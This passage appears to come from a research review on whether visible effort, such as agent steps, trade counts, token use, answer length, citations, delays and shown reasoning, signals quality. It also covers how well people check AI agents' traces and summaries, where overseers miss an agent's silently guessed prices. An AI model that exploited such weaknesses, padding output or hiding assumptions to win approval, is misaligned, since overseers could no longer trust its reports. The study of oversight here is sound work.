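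More attempts can raise success as well. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, the best of the 19 agents solved 79% of the 500 tasks, but 445 tasks, or 89%, were solved by at least one agent. The benchmark's tests identify the working solution automatically, but a principal without such tests would have 19 proposed fixes to check. The 89% also greatly overstates how dependable the agents were as a group, since only 29 tasks were solved by all 19.

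These agents failed every attempt at the remaining 55 tasks, which used 12.4% of all the computing. Twelve of those tasks needed no more than ten changes in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take under an hour. The best agents found the right file every time but usually repaired a symptom of the bug rather than its cause. One agent took 61 steps and edited four files trying to stop a plotting library from doubling its image resolution. The correct repair was three lines in a different file, which the agent had already found.

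#### What the steps consist of

Two runs of nearly the same length can be very different. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that worked on a one-line bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The one running Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps, made a single edit, checked it several times and solved the task. The one running GPT-4 took 36 steps, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

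They found that an agent's habits predicted its success better than the length of its runs did. Across the 19 agents, the number of tasks solved had a correlation of 0.68 with how late an agent made its first edit, −0.78 with the share of its first ten steps spent on edits, and 0.50 with the share of all its steps spent testing its work. In general, the agents that read the code before changing it did better.

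The number of tests an agent runs is also an imperfect sign of competence. An agent built on the Doubao model spent 0.1% of its steps on testing and still solved 78% of the tasks. In *TensorBench*, whether an agent ran the standard Python testing tool was roughly unrelated to whether it succeeded. Only 33 of Claude 4.7's 129 successful runs used that tool. Mehtiyev and Assunção's correlations also compare agents with one another, and several of those agents share a model. The correlations can help identify strong agents, but they don't show that making a weak agent wait before editing or run more tests would improve it.

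### What frequent traders earn

Brokerage records let researchers compare activity with financial results over several years. In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied 66,465 households that held shares through a large American discount broker between 1991 and 1996. They sorted the households into five equal groups by turnover, the share of a portfolio that its owner replaced each month.

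| Average monthly turnover | Monthly return before trading costs | Monthly return after trading costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19% | 1.48% | 1.47% |
| 1.24% | 1.47% | 1.41% |
| 2.89% | 1.49% | 1.36% |
| 5.98% | 1.51% | 1.27% |
| 21.49% | 1.55% | 1.01% |

After costs, the most active households earned 11.4% a year and the least active 18.5%, while the market returned 17.9%. Before costs, the groups' returns were almost the same. For trades above $1,000, buying and later selling a share cost about 4% of its value on average, with about three points going to commission and one to the gap between buying and selling prices. The most active group replaced its whole portfolio more than two and a half times a year, so it paid these costs repeatedly for trades that gained it very little.

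Barber and Odean also compared each household's return with what it would have earned by keeping the portfolio it held at the start of the year. This accounts for differences in the shares households started with. The most active group trailed its start-of-year portfolios by 0.59 percentage points a month, and the least active group by 0.02. The average household would have earned about two percentage points more a year by leaving its shares alone.

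Barber and Odean attributed the heavy trading to overconfidence. Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019) dispute that in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*. Their model, in which rational households face costs when they adjust their portfolios, also produced lower net returns for heavier traders. Both sides accept that the households that traded most had the lowest returns after costs, but they disagree about why people trade so much.

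Results varied widely within each group, though. A quarter of all households beat the market by more than half a percentage point a month after costs, so high turnover alone would not identify a particular household as a bad investor. Trading should also reduce returns less where commissions are lower than they were in the 1990s.

These households were investing their own money, so their accounts cannot show whether clients reward managers for trading often. Dow and Gorton's model, in which managers make useless trades because clients cannot tell whether an inactive manager is being patient or idle, therefore does not apply to them.

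#### Contests between AI traders

The research lab nof1 ran the first season of Alpha Arena, a public trading contest for language models, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. According to AI World, nof1 gave six models the same prompts and $10,000 each in real money. The models traded cryptocurrency derivatives without human help.

Four of the six models lost money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 each finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. The combined value of the six accounts fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

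The two winners traded little early on. *Why GPT‑5 Lost 72% While Chinese AI Models Gained 32%* (ShiZhen AI, 2025) lists 22 trades for Qwen and nine for DeepSeek by 23 October. Qwen was up 32%, although only seven of its trades had made money, and DeepSeek was up 22%. Eleven days later, Qwen's gain had fallen to 22% and DeepSeek's to 5%. When a few large bets can move an account this much, its balance on any one day is weak evidence of skill. *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* reports that nof1 itself warned against treating the results as a definitive ranking, because the contest was short, used little capital and had no statistical controls.

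HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) describes a larger contest that began in April 2026, in which ten models traded currencies, precious metals and a share index for six weeks, each starting with $100,000. DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000 trades. DeepSeek lost 15.1%, the largest loss of the ten, and Claude also lost a substantial amount. The three models with the best returns, Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi and Seed, made between 500 and 800 trades each, and Qwen gained 9.9%. Grok made only about 200 trades and was not among the best three, so the results do not support a simple rule that fewer trades are better.

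Ten accounts are too few to settle the question. A correlation between trades and returns would have to be stronger than about 0.63, positive or negative, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With Alpha Arena's six accounts, the threshold is about 0.81. Both thresholds are too low, because they are calculated as if the accounts were independent, but all the models in a contest traded in the same markets during the same weeks.

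DeepSeek's record shows how hard the results are to interpret. One version came second in Alpha Arena after making few trades at the start, and a later version came last in Hong Kong with more than 1,000. Overtrading might explain the difference, but so might the changes in model, markets and trading period. HKU Business School also notes that DeepSeek used relatively high leverage, borrowing heavily to enlarge its bets. To separate these explanations, researchers would need many accounts per model and each account's fees, as Barber and Odean had for the households.

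### Tokens as a measure of productivity

The token rankings at Meta and Amazon reflected a wider belief in 2026 that heavy AI use was a sign of productivity. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. Munis (2026) reported his remark in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, which also described Meta's leaderboard of more than 85,000 employees. Those employees used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The highest-ranked user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

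The leaderboard closed two days after the press first reported on it, and accounts of why differ. According to a notice on the site, it closed because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta said the employee who ran it had taken it down without being asked. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) instead attributes the closure to concern about rewarding consumption over meaningful impact ("tokenmaxxing" is the popular name for using as many tokens as possible). The notice is more direct evidence, but people at Meta also had reasons not to publicize that the rankings had encouraged waste.

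heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that Amazon had a formal goal of getting 80% of its developers to use AI every week. Amazon also had a ranking called KiroRank, which employees climbed by running useless tasks, and closed it in May. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon had told staff that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching the numbers anyway. An employer can therefore unintentionally turn a count into a target just by displaying it.

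Employees elsewhere described how they raised their totals. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, an engineer at Microsoft described asking an AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it build prototypes of features that nobody intended to use. The engineer wanted to avoid being seen as using too little AI, not to top the rankings. At Salesforce, which showed engineers a minimum expected spend, some looked up what their colleagues had spent and aimed for slightly more than the average. These accounts come from a few people, so they show how people inflate their totals but not how common the practice is.

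#### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This happens because people who want to raise a number will do it the easiest way, which may have little to do with what made the number informative.

Suppose one engineer uses 100 million tokens a month and another uses 50 million, and the first gets twice as much useful work out of agents. Ranking them by token count gives the correct order. Their employer then publishes such a ranking, and the second engineer raises their total to 130 million by leaving an agent running overnight on a prototype the engineer plans to discard. The ranking is now wrong, and the first engineer has a reason to do the same. Neither has much reason to stop, because the employer pays for the tokens.

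Goodhart's law describes how a useful measure can stop being useful when it becomes a target, but it doesn't establish that the measure was useful to begin with. To test that, researchers need a workplace where nobody has set a target. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied such a workplace at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They matched the tokens that 404 engineers used over five weeks with the engineers' commits (saved changes to the code).

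Output rose much more slowly than token use. Across different weeks for the same engineer, commits grew roughly in proportion to tokens raised to the power 0.13. Doubling the tokens was associated with about 10% more commits, and using ten times as many with about 35% more. The estimate for a doubling is quite uncertain, with a range of 2% to 25%, but even 25% is far below the 100% increase that a proportional relationship would give.

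The token count was also a poor way to compare people. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, engineers used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens in a week near the top for token use as in a week near the bottom. Most of the variation came from stable differences between engineers, some of whom did far more of their work through agents than others. A new AI model could also raise the count, because engineers used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits in weeks on the newer model.

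Some workplace analytics vendors try to fix the measure by dividing token costs by the amount of code engineers deliver. At JetBrains, engineers who made twice their usual number of commits in a week used only about 1.2 times their usual tokens, so their tokens per commit fell by about 40%. The same engineer would look far more efficient in a busy week than in a quiet one, even if they used the agent the same way. The ratio also counts any agent work that never leads to a commit as waste.

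Commits are only a rough measure of results. They don't show code quality, and they leave out design work and reviews of other people's code. In a separate survey, JetBrains staff in technical roles reported using coding agents for something other than writing code, such as research or planning, in 89% of their evaluations. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that up to two fifths of token use did not vary with the week's commits, but their data could not show how much of that use was useful. Their study is still good evidence that token use is a poor measure of output. Engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so the results can't show what would happen if an employer made them use more.

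Figures from other companies show a similar pattern. Agarwal and colleagues cite data from the analytics company Jellyfish in which the heaviest tenth of users merged nearly three times as many pull requests per week as the lightest tenth, but each merged request cost about 300 times as much in tokens. Vendors only partly disclose their methods, so the exact figures deserve less confidence than those from JetBrains.

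#### The case for leaderboards

*Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026) concludes that the harms of leaderboards for AI use largely outweigh the benefits. Rankings can lead people to run pointless jobs, fear for their positions and keep their best methods to themselves. The best argument for leaderboards is that they get people to try the tools. Conaway writes for DORA, a research programme on how software teams perform, whose survey found that about 30% of developers trusted AI output only a little or not at all. A ranking gives hesitant developers a reason to experiment. It can also reveal heavy users who have found good ways of working and could teach their colleagues.

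Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, defended heavy token use by saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. This may be true, but it is a single case, and a manager picked it because the engineer was already outstanding. The engineers at JetBrains who used twice as many tokens as their colleagues made only about 8% more commits.

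Shopify's experience suggests that a company can keep counting tokens and avoid some of the harm. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, then renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering checks what the heaviest users are doing, and if someone's spending jumps within a day, the company cuts off their access until they confirm the jump was deliberate. Gergely reports that this has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's own systems. The evidence comes from the executive who runs the scheme, but the design makes sense because anyone who inflated their count would have to explain it.

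Total token use is a crude measure even of adoption. The heaviest third of agent users at JetBrains consumed 79% of the tokens, so a company's total could grow quickly while most of its staff hardly changed their habits. Agarwal and colleagues recommend counting how many engineers use agents on most working days.

By August 2026, many people seem to have lost faith in the token counts their employers were still using. In LeadDev's survey, 58% of respondents said that their organisation measured AI's impact by token use. 57% called this an ineffective way to gauge real value, and 19% called it effective. The survey measures opinion, so it cannot show that the counts misled anyone.

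In an October memo to its engineers, Amazon called token counts a "deeply flawed" way to gauge productivity but also claimed that its measures of AI use "correlate well with the outputs that matter" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Both can be true, since a measure may track output loosely across thousands of people and still be useless for judging one of them. The memo encouraged managers to find out why the lightest users on their teams avoid AI and to check whether the heaviest users are producing more.

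## Experiments on people who read longer answers

Records of tokens and trades can show how activity relates to results, but not how people judge the activity they see. Researchers have studied those judgments in experiments, most of which use short chatbot answers. These experiments build on older research about persuasive arguments, works of art and websites.

### Quantity and effort before chatbots

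Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave students either three or nine arguments for a new university exam. Some students got strong arguments and others got weak ones, and only some expected the exam to come in soon enough to affect them. Students who didn't expect to be affected agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Among students who expected to take the exam, reading nine arguments instead of three increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. People seem to go by the number of arguments when they have little reason to read them closely.

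Kruger and colleagues (2004) proposed that people also use an "effort heuristic", judging a thing's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. Big Think reports that they told half their participants that a poem had taken four hours to write and the other half that it had taken 18. The second group rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it. The encyclopedia article *Effort heuristic* describes their second experiment, in which people judged two paintings by one artist. Half believed *12 Lines* had taken four hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half believed the opposite. People preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that one had.

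Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. According to *The effort heuristic*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, they confirmed the result with the paintings but not the one with the poem, and a revised second attempt with the poem had mixed results. People who judged the paintings could compare two working times, which may have made effort easier to use as a cue.

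The effect also depends on what people believe about effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, exposed some participants to the idea that good art takes effort and others to the idea that it takes talent. They concluded that people's inferences from effort to quality are highly malleable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, found an "effort-derogation effect", in which greater effort counted against drawings from a creativity test when people judged them.

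Buell and Norton (2011) studied visible labour, or effort that customers can watch. People who used a simulated travel website valued the service more if the waiting screen showed which airlines the site was searching. They could even prefer a site that made them wait like this to one that returned identical results at once. *Effort Heuristic*, by the marketing agency Cocomore, gives such loading screens as an example for businesses to follow. A coding agent provides a similar display when it lists files as it opens them.

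### Longer explanations and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of length with language models, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each that a model had already answered. Two hundred participants saw multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. The other 101 saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. For each question, participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

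In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people's confidence matched the models' accuracy by sorting the estimates into bands and calculating

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|.

Here *n*ₘ is the number of estimates in band *m*, and *N* is the total number. If people gave one group of answers a 90% chance of being right and 60% of those answers were right, the gap for that group would be 30 percentage points. The average gap was about 29 points in the experiments with GPT-3.5. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

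People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, participants gave the correct one the higher probability 59% to 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants could not see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

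#### What the extra words did

For the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of three lengths. They set no length limit for the long version and told the models to use as few words as possible for the short one. The third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The table shows the median word count for each.

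| Model | Long | Short | Answer and confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Each length also came in three degrees of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"), which made nine versions. Each of the 179 participants saw each question only once, but across the group each question appeared about equally often in every version.

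People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none. The evidence for the first difference was strong. Its Bayes factor was 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if the difference was real as if it was not. The Bayes factor for the second difference was above 100.

The models chose their answers before they wrote the explanations, so extra length could not make the answers more accurate. Longer explanations also did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and they made readers more confident in both. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, readers gave the right one the higher probability 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none, and the statistical test favoured no difference by about four to one.

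The effect of length is better supported than the estimate of how overconfident people were. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' own confidence ranged evenly from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would look overconfident on this set. The choice of questions cannot explain the effect of length, because the same questions appeared with answers of every length.

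The phrase "I am not sure" also had a strong effect. It lowered people's confidence at every length, so readers noticed the warning even in long answers. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the stated confidence matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at spotting wrong answers.

The participants' own answers did not improve, however. In 82% of the multiple-choice cases, they chose the same answer as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who learn that an answer is doubtful may still not have a better one.

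Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on people's preferences may be part of the cause. People tend to prefer detailed explanations, so models may learn to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be. Language models used as raters also often give higher scores to longer answers.

#### Padding and real detail

Longer explanations usually contain more reasons as well as more words, so readers may become more confident because of the reasons rather than the length. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two effects using reviews of scientific papers. They took ten reviews and made "uselessly elongated" versions by adding unnecessary explanatory text, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then gave researchers who had not seen the reviews before either the original or the long version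 of a review. According to a summary by Steyvers and colleagues, readers found the longer reviews more persuasive and informative although the information was the same.

This is the best evidence here that length alone can impress people. It also suggests that expertise does not fully protect them, since these readers knew the field and what reviews are for.

Researchers may have learned from experience to respect long reviews, though. *On the peer review reports* (2023) used 85,093 records from Publons, a service that tracks peer reviews, and found that papers with longer referee reports tended to receive more citations later. This does not prove that long reports improve papers, because referees may write more about papers that interest them. But if length is even a loose sign of care among human referees, it is reasonable for readers to rely on it, except when someone has padded the text.

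### Catching errors in short, medium and long answers

Confidence matters to an overseer, but so does finding mistakes. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 24 people who worked in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare could do this. Each person judged 15 answers from GPT-5 to questions adapted from the Watson-Glaser test, a standard test of critical thinking. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers left the reasoning unchanged and planted an error in the final conclusion.

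The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and Friedman and colleagues divided them into three groups by length. The table gives their estimates of how often people judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right answers | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

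People caught wrong answers of medium length about twice as often as short ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this length may give readers enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

The number of questions is a bigger weakness than the number of people. With seven wrong answers spread over three groups, each group has only two or three, so one unusual question can greatly change a group's result. Suppose the medium-length group has two wrong answers, and readers catch one 80% of the time and the other 28%, for an average of 54%. If the first had been as hard to catch as the second, the average would have been 28%, and medium-length answers would have looked no better than the rest. The statistical model allowed for differences in difficulty between questions, but it had very few questions to estimate them from.

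Friedman and colleagues also did not set answer length. GPT-5 wrote more for some questions than for others, and each question appeared at only one length. GPT-5 may therefore have written long answers to difficult questions, where errors were hard to spot for reasons other than length. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the same question appeared at all three lengths, and people made thousands of judgements at each length.

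The two sets of results do not contradict each other. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer answers raised people's confidence without helping them tell right from wrong. Friedman and colleagues did not measure confidence, and their readers did about as badly with long wrong answers as with short ones. Their small study is a reason not to conclude that the shortest answer is always the safest, since a reader needs some reasoning to check, but it is too weak to establish that there is a best length or what it would be.

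Patient readers could also find the planted errors from the text alone, because the conclusion contradicted the reasoning. Some participants noticed this, and one wrote that "there is a switch at the end". Careful reading would not reveal a false claim about something outside the text, such as an agent's claim to have read a file that it never opened.

### Citations that nobody opens

Citations suggest that someone has looked things up. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (AAAI 2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. 303 people each typed ten of their own questions into a website and got ChatGPT answers of up to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some people saw web pages found by searching for the text of the answer, while others saw citations picked at random from those for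 earlier participants' questions.

People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did, so the readers were at least somewhat sensitive to quality.

People checked the citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or slightly under 10%. To check, they just had to hold the mouse over a citation number, which revealed the web address, but more than half of the people who received citations never did. Those who did check tended to trust the answer less, but the experiment cannot show whether checking lowered their trust or distrust made them check.

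Ding and colleagues expected more citations to produce more trust, but people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People shown five were more likely to check them. The researchers suggest that one citation may be enough to reassure a reader. If so, an overseer may respond to whether a report cites any sources, and adding more would do little to increase the overseer's trust.

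Sources can still help readers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. The different results probably depend on whether people read the sources and whether the sources contain anything that could expose the error, since a list of random web pages can only reassure readers.

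### Slower answers

People may also take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use GPT-4o for tasks such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague who struggled to focus. Depending on their group, participants waited two, nine or 20 seconds for each reply to begin, and the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. All groups used the same model, but the replies were not identical because participants wrote their own prompts.

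People who waited longer found the replies more thoughtful. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.76 after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20. People also rated the replies slightly more useful after nine seconds (6.44) than after two (6.19). The delay had no significant effect on how clear or relevant the replies seemed, how much people trusted the information, how many prompts they wrote or how often they copied the model's text.

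Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 63 said that it made little or no difference, 43 took it to mean that the AI was thinking or processing, and others suspected a poor connection or another technical fault. Felicia Tan, the lead author, told WSN, New York University's student newspaper, that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful "could just make it slow". People rated the slower model as more thoughtful but did not trust it more, which supports a narrower claim than Tan's.

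In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), people rated virtual characters as less competent when the characters took longer to reply, and were less willing to talk to them again. A long pause is awkward in conversation, but people may expect a model to need some time for a writing task. As with the poem and the paintings, how people interpret effort depends on what they think the task requires.

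Tan and colleagues tested durations of seconds, whereas an agent may work for hours. Thoughtfulness ratings barely changed between nine and 20 seconds, so their results give no reason to think that the effect keeps growing.

### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show users some of their reasoning before an answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) measured how people use this reasoning as well as how they feel about it. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and predict whether a company would hire each of 40 candidates. Participants made a first decision alone, then saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro and made a final one. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

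For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same two ratings, one for education and one for experience. For the last 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined the right answer. Chen and colleagues told participants that the AI did not have this rating. They designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second.

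One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw three lines that all led to it.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, first half | Agreement with the AI, second half | Gain in accuracy from first half to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
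| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Participants did better with the extra rating, but those who saw the AI's reasoning gained less from it. They also agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often in the second half, when they had important information that the AI lacked. Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made people trust the AI too much and so use their own knowledge less.

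People who saw reasoning may have gained less partly because they had less room to improve. In the first half, they followed the AI a little more, which was usually the right choice, and Chen and colleagues report that this made them modestly more accurate. The higher agreement in the second half is therefore better evidence of crowding out than the difference in gains.

Showing three lines of reasoning had about the same effect as showing one. Chen and colleagues had expected a difference because older research on persuasion found that more elaborate messages tend to persuade more. In both this experiment and the one comparing one citation with five, people responded to the presence of support and hardly at all to its quantity, which counts against the idea that trust simply rises with the amount shown. The results for explanations and padded reviews remain the best evidence that quantity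 also matters.

#### When readers cannot check the answer

Palod and colleagues studied people who had no good way to verify an answer. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

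| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures support this only for one-sided explanations, and only weakly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, so by this measure the reasoning helped them.

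The groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance. Only the increases in accepted right answers come close to 14 points. Readers who saw arguments for and against did best on wrong answers, but their seven-point improvement could also be due to chance.

People's helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to what helped them judge answers correctly. They rated the one-sided arguments as helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer in 87% of cases and judged it correctly in 56%, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not find it helpful. A reader who is satisfied with an explanation may therefore be less careful than one who finds it confusing.

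### Shorter answers and credibility

*Shorter and Simpler* (2025) offers some evidence that answers can be shortened without seeming less credible. In this experiment, 194 people asked Google's Gemini about four health topics. Some could choose to adjust its responses, some had to adjust them, and the rest could not. Adjusting the responses gave people a greater sense of control, and those who felt more in control were more satisfied with the answers and found the source more credible.

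They were also more inclined to check facts. This combination is useful because, in Ding and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted an answer more were less likely to check it. But people who intend to check don't always do so, and participants in that experiment checked fewer than one in ten answers.

The benefit in the experiment was associated with readers' feeling of control over length, and it might have been the same for people who chose longer answers. The experiment therefore does not show that short answers are more credible than long ones when readers cannot choose the length, and it gives no reason to think that people will trust an agent more simply because it writes less. It does suggest offering an overseer of agents a brief report with the option to expand it.

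### From single answers to long work

The participants in these experiments judged one short text at a time. The long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used had a median length of at most 115 words, and the padded reviews averaged 755 words. An agent may deliver a forty-page report and changes to hundreds of files. Readers might trust such a report even more, but they might also become suspicious of it or read only the first page. *Believing the Machine* (Shipton, Hartley and colleagues, 2026) proposes three further experiments on confident and elaborate wording, but these would also use ChatGPT-style outputs.

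Judging a long piece of work also differs from the task most participants had, which was to decide whether an answer was right or wrong. An agent's work is often right in most places and wrong in a few, and the overseer has to find the errors. Someone who accurately estimates that a report is 95% correct may still not know which part to check.

Most of the readers knew little about the subject, and some of the researchers chose them for that reason. An engineer overseeing a coding agent can run the program or look through the agent's trace, and so may not need to rely on how the report looks. People who say in a questionnaire that they trust an answer may also not rely on it in practice. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one cue, whereas users in real conversations meet many cues at once. Records of those conversations reveal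 little about what people privately believe or later decide.

The stakes were also low. Even where participants earned money for correct judgements, a mistake cost them no more than 25 cents. In Petty and Cacioppo's experiment, students with nothing at stake went by the number of arguments, while those who expected to sit the exam went by their quality. An engineer who must answer for a failed release has more reason to read closely than a paid volunteer, so these experiments may overstate how much length alone would impress the engineer. But an engineer with too much to read closely may still fall back on length.

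## Experiments on people who check an agent's trace

An overseer can read an agent's trace to see how it reached its answer, instead of judging the answer by its appearance. Researchers have only recently begun to test how well people check traces, mostly in small studies.

The most direct evidence comes from three studies at Microsoft Research. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code for its user. As it works, it displays its plan, a description of every action, a summary of each group of actions, and screenshots. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

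### Missed errors in a full trace

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and saw the full list of steps and summaries for each. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online shopping cart, and another was to list a recipe site's tuna appetizers. The third was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times a year, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

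Participants working with the agent got the wrong answer in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the appetizer task and ten of twelve at the aquarium pass task. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. A $5 error in the price of one child's ticket changes the result by $20 over four visits without making it look less plausible.

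The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not count such default choices as errors unless the participant had specified something else, so the failure count would have been higher under a stricter standard.

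Participants found the trace verbose and repetitive, and some had doubts that they didn't follow up. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it." But everyone had the same full trace, so the study cannot show that its length caused the mistakes. Some of the failures were also due to the agent's limitations, since a participant who noticed that a price was missing would still not have the right one.

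### Three summaries of the agent's work

The second study tested whether a summary would help. Participants imagined that they were returning to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They could always open the full trace, but they started with one of three summaries:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written account with citations, whose underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots
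- a list of requirements that the answer had to meet, with ticks for those the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who approved wrong answers often explained that the process seemed sound. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another that the steps "seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it mostly shows what the agent set out to do. A step such as "Look up the ticket price" looks sensible even if the agent guessed the price.

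Seeing the process could also help participants find an error. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. A list of requirements encourages the same comparison between the agent's steps and the task. Dissanayake and colleagues describe a case from their coding experiment in which an agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the fault, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

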